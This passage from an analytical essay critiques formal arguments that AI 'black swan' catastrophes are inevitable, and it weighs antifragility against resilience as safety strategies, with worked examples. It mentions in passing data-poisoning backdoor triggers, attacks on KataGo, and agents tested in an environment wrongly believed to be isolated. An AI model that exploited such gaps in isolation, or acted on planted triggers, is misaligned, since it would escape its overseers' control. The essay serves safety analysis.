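
and the best action still looks best. They suggest that short decision horizons may therefore reduce the effects of irrationality.

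But the proof treats each action's reward as a fixed number. The drone company makes only one choice per parcel and still gets it wrong, because the reward for the short route depends on chance. To fit the crash into this framework, we have to treat it as a separate state that the drone reaches at a second step. So the theorem depends on how we count steps, and it doesn't show that one-off decisions are safe.

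Theorem 2 extends the result to any number of steps when there are only two states. Its proof assumes that no rewards arrive before the last step, and without that assumption the result is false. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it hard earns an extra $1 today but has a 1% chance of breaking it, which costs $1,000 tomorrow. An owner who treats 1% as zero will run it hard and lose about $9 on average. Even when the assumption holds, such an owner would be indifferent between a 1% chance of disaster and none.

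Theorem 3 gives the first case in which misperception is harmful. With three states and two steps, any distortion of probabilities leads to the wrong policy for some choice of P and R, even if the decision-maker perceives every reward correctly. A function w that keeps probabilities in the right order can still distort the differences between them, and with three possible outcomes those differences affect which action is best.

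Theorem 4 compares perceived and true values. As the decision-maker collects more data, the estimated value of a policy approaches the perceived value V′(π), which may differ from the true value V(π). A lower bound on this difference is

|V′(π) − V(π)| ≥ k × [(M − B) × ε_min − B × ε] × (M − B) × C / M².

Here M is the largest possible loss, B is the loss above which the decision-maker underrates losses by more than C, and k is an unspecified positive constant. The probability of each black swan lies between ε_min and ε.

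The part in square brackets can be negative, and then the bound is trivial, because an absolute value is always greater than a negative number. Suppose M is $1,000, ε_min is 0.5% and ε is 1%. If B is $100, the bracket is 3.5 and the bound guarantees a difference, but if B is $400, the bracket is −1 and there is no such guarantee. Lee and colleagues state that the bound holds only under specific conditions, but they leave this qualification out when they explain the bound.

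Theorem 5 concerns how soon a decision-maker will meet a black swan. It claims that the probability is at least δ once the number of steps reaches

ln(δ/p_min) / ln(1 − p_max) + 1,

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest chances of a black swan at each step. If both are 0.1% and δ is 99%, this gives about −6,900 steps, which would mean that a black swan is already 99% likely at the first step. The proof divides an inequality by a negative logarithm without reversing it. It also calculates the chance of first meeting a black swan at exactly step t, when the question is whether one happens by then.

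Elementary probability gives the right answer. If each step is independent and has the same chance p of a black swan, the chance of at least one in t steps is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

If p is 0.1%, this probability is 63% after 1,000 steps and 99% after about 4,600. The paper advises people to re-examine their beliefs more often when black swans are more frequent, and this advice still holds after the correction.

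### From a possible mistake to an inevitable one

Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, build on these theorems to argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They measure the harm from misperception by a robustness gap,

Δ = V(π*) − V(π′),

where π* is the truly best policy and π′ is the one that looks best to the decision-maker. They say that a black swan has occurred when this gap is large. The drone company's gap is $3.05 per flight.

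This is an odd way to identify a catastrophe. If the company wrongly believed that most drones would crash, it would ground them all and earn nothing. Its gap would be $8, more than twice as large, even though no drone had crashed. Disasters can also happen when the gap is zero. If only one drone in 1,000 crashed on the short route, that route would be the best choice, worth $8.99, but some drones would still crash.

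Jin and Lee then derive a lower bound on the gap from three conditions:

- The decision-maker judges the truly best policy almost correctly: |V(π*) − V′(π*)| ≤ e.
- The decision-maker badly misjudges the chosen policy: |V(π′) − V′(π′)| ≥ c.
- The chosen policy looks better than the truly best one by at most d: V′(π′) − V′(π*) ≤ d.

If c is greater than d + e, then

Δ ≥ c − (d + e) > 0.

In the drone example, the company thinks the short route is worth $10 when it is worth $4.95, so c is $5.05. It judges the long route correctly, so e is zero. The short route looks $2 better than the long one, so d is $2. The bound is $5.05 − $2 = $3.05, which equals the company's loss.

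When c is greater than d + e, the decision-maker can't underrate the chosen policy, even though the absolute value in the second condition seems to allow it. The chosen policy looks at least as good as the truly best one, so if it were better than it looks by more than e, it would beat the best possible policy. The proof is therefore sound, but it is hard to show that real systems meet the conditions, since the second one already assumes a serious misjudgement.

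Jin and Lee justify that assumption with two earlier results: the lower bound in Theorem 4, which can be negative, and their own Theorem 3.3. They present Theorem 3.3 as an adaptation of Theorem 3, but it reverses the logic. In Theorem 3, Lee and colleagues showed that any distortion of probabilities leads to the wrong choice in some environment. Jin and Lee claim that for any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a misperception that leads to a catastrophic choice.

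Taken literally, this claim is false, because if every action in every state earns the same reward, no choice can be worse than another. The claim is plausible for environments where disasters can happen, but even there, being able to construct a misperception doesn't mean that anyone has it. One can just as easily construct a correct perception of any environment. Jin and Lee nonetheless say that "black swan events are inevitable" wherever rare and severe outcomes are possible.

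Jin and Lee also infer from disagreement among experts that the gap is permanent. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe and others think the danger is negligible, so at least one group must be wrong. But the people who are wrong may not be running the system, and they may not stay wrong. A false belief also doesn't always lead to a bad decision. In the table above, a company that thinks a crash costs $400 instead of $1,000 still chooses the right route, as long as it knows how likely a crash is.

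### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call black swans inevitable may mean that any possible disaster will happen sooner or later, that some kinds of failure will always be unknown, or that nobody can reduce the harm. The evidence differs greatly among these three claims.

Any event with a fixed chance of happening in each of a series of independent trials will almost surely happen if the trials go on long enough. This follows from the formula above and does not depend on distorted perceptions, but it may not hold if the chance keeps shrinking. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening every year is 99% likely to happen within 44 years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that the disaster ever happens is only 19%. With a slower decline, such as 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the disaster will still almost surely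 happen eventually, although there is a 47% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years.

These figures are also for a disaster that people already know about. An event that everyone expects eventually is not a black swan when it happens, so the formula alone can't show that black swans are inevitable.

Experience gives good support to the claim that unknown kinds of failure always remain, but nobody has proved it in general. Jin and Lee point to the history of attacks on image classifiers. Researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. They then found that physical objects could do so too, and that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in the training data. Many people dismissed such attacks as impractical until someone demonstrated them. Similarly, the developer of KataGo, a Go-playing program, trained it to resist known attacks, and researchers then found new ones.

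No algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs in every situation, but this theorem does not prove that every system has an undiscovered weakness. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a programmer can check a program's move in all of them. Nobody can list every situation that a system might face in a hospital or a city, so it is reasonable to assume that some kinds of failure there are still unknown. No record of known failures can show that all of them have been found.

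A company can reduce the harm from disasters even if they are inevitable, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Jin and Lee claim otherwise. If a company cuts the daily chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of one within ten years falls from 97% to 31%, although a disaster is still inevitable in the long run. A company can also reduce the damage that each disaster does.

### Learning from shocks

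Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve when shocks hit them, whereas resilient things only survive them. Jin and Lee think AI safety should aim for antifragility. They criticise developers who treat one successful robustness test as proof of safety, and recommend continual stress tests, outside testers, regular reviews after release and a shared public list of known weaknesses.

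Their formal definition uses regret, the average gap between what a decision-maker earned and what it could have earned. Suppose developers revise their model of the world from time to time, and Δ(t) is the average robustness gap under version t. After T versions, the regret is

[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T.

The system is antifragile if its average regret falls as T grows and fragile if it rises. If the drone company discovers its mistake after three versions and switches to the long route, its gaps are 3.05, 3.05, 3.05, 0 and 0. Its average regret stays at 3.05 for the first three versions, then falls to 2.29 after the fourth and 1.83 after the fifth.

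An average can also fall while a system gets worse. Gaps of 8, 1, 2 and 3 give regrets of 8, 4.5, 3.7 and 3.5, so this system counts as antifragile although its gap has tripled since the second version. A bigger problem is that measuring the gap requires knowing the best policy in the real world, which nobody knows if some dangers are still undiscovered. Jin and Lee instead allow developers to compare their system with the best model they could feasibly build. But if that model leaves out an undiscovered danger, the regret can fall to zero while the danger remains.

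*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) gives an earlier definition of antifragility, which requires total regret to grow more slowly than the amount of change in the environment. If regret grew with the square root of change, for example, four times as much change would only double the regret. A system that meets this definition handles volatility well but still does worse when there is more of it, so it isn't antifragile in Taleb's sense.

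Even this may be unattainable in the worst case. Let V be the total amount by which the best action shifts over T steps. For some sequences of changes, regret can't grow more slowly than

√(T × (1 + V)).

If conditions keep changing at a steady rate, V and this limit both grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per step never shrinks to zero. Jin replies that the worst-case sequences are unpredictable by design, while real environments have patterns that a system could learn. This reply is fair for ordinary changes but weaker for black swans, and Jin acknowledges that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude the surprises that the theory is supposed to cover.

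A system can learn from a shock only if it survives. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses the term "one-way doors" for irreversible failures, such as runaway automation or the use of AI to make biological weapons. If each new kind of shock has a 10% chance of destroying a system, the system has a 35% chance of surviving ten. People who study only the survivors will see systems that improved after every shock, and may conclude that shocks are good for systems.

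Aviation has learned much from crashes because each one left the rest of the industry intact. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood", and note that the lessons of a catastrophe can help prevent a second one but not the first. Many copies of one AI model can fail at the same time, which could leave fewer working systems in which to apply the lesson.

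Jin and Lee accept much of this. They propose learning from small, recoverable failures in simulations and isolated test environments, while keeping ordinary safeguards. This is sensible as long as the small failures resemble the large ones and the isolation works. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated.

They also concede that avoiding every black swan is unrealistic, and say the practical goal is to reduce the gap over time. This goal doesn't depend on their argument for inevitability, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is merely possible has the same reason to look for weaknesses and fix them.

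### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt.

They developed the argument a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is computer security. After self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, companies paid people to report weaknesses, improved their browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds weaknesses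 on a scale no person could match has been freely available for years, and it has mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions delay access only briefly, because openly available models are only months behind the best restricted ones, and that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective. Resilience spreads the defences across society. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

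This is a strong reply to the argument from inevitability, because people can limit a kind of harm without knowing what will cause it. But they still need to know which kind of harm to prepare for. Screening DNA orders, for example, doesn't protect against a cyberattack. Spare capacity and emergency plans cover more kinds of harm, but no measure covers all of them.

The history of computer security is also only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect a similar period with AI. They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies poorly defended, and say that governments have so far done little to build resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes current resilience efforts as "uneven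 and largely untested", and treats resilience as an additional layer of defence alongside technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

The strongest disagreement is about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that makes it far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. Defences that take a decade to build would then arrive too late. The early internet offers little guidance because its attackers did not become dramatically more capable within months. Even if AI progress were slow, resilience would depend on surviving the first shock, as antifragility does.

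It can still work against a survivable shock even if nobody predicts the attack, as it did for Hugging Face in July 2026. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, which most of the schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about don't have.
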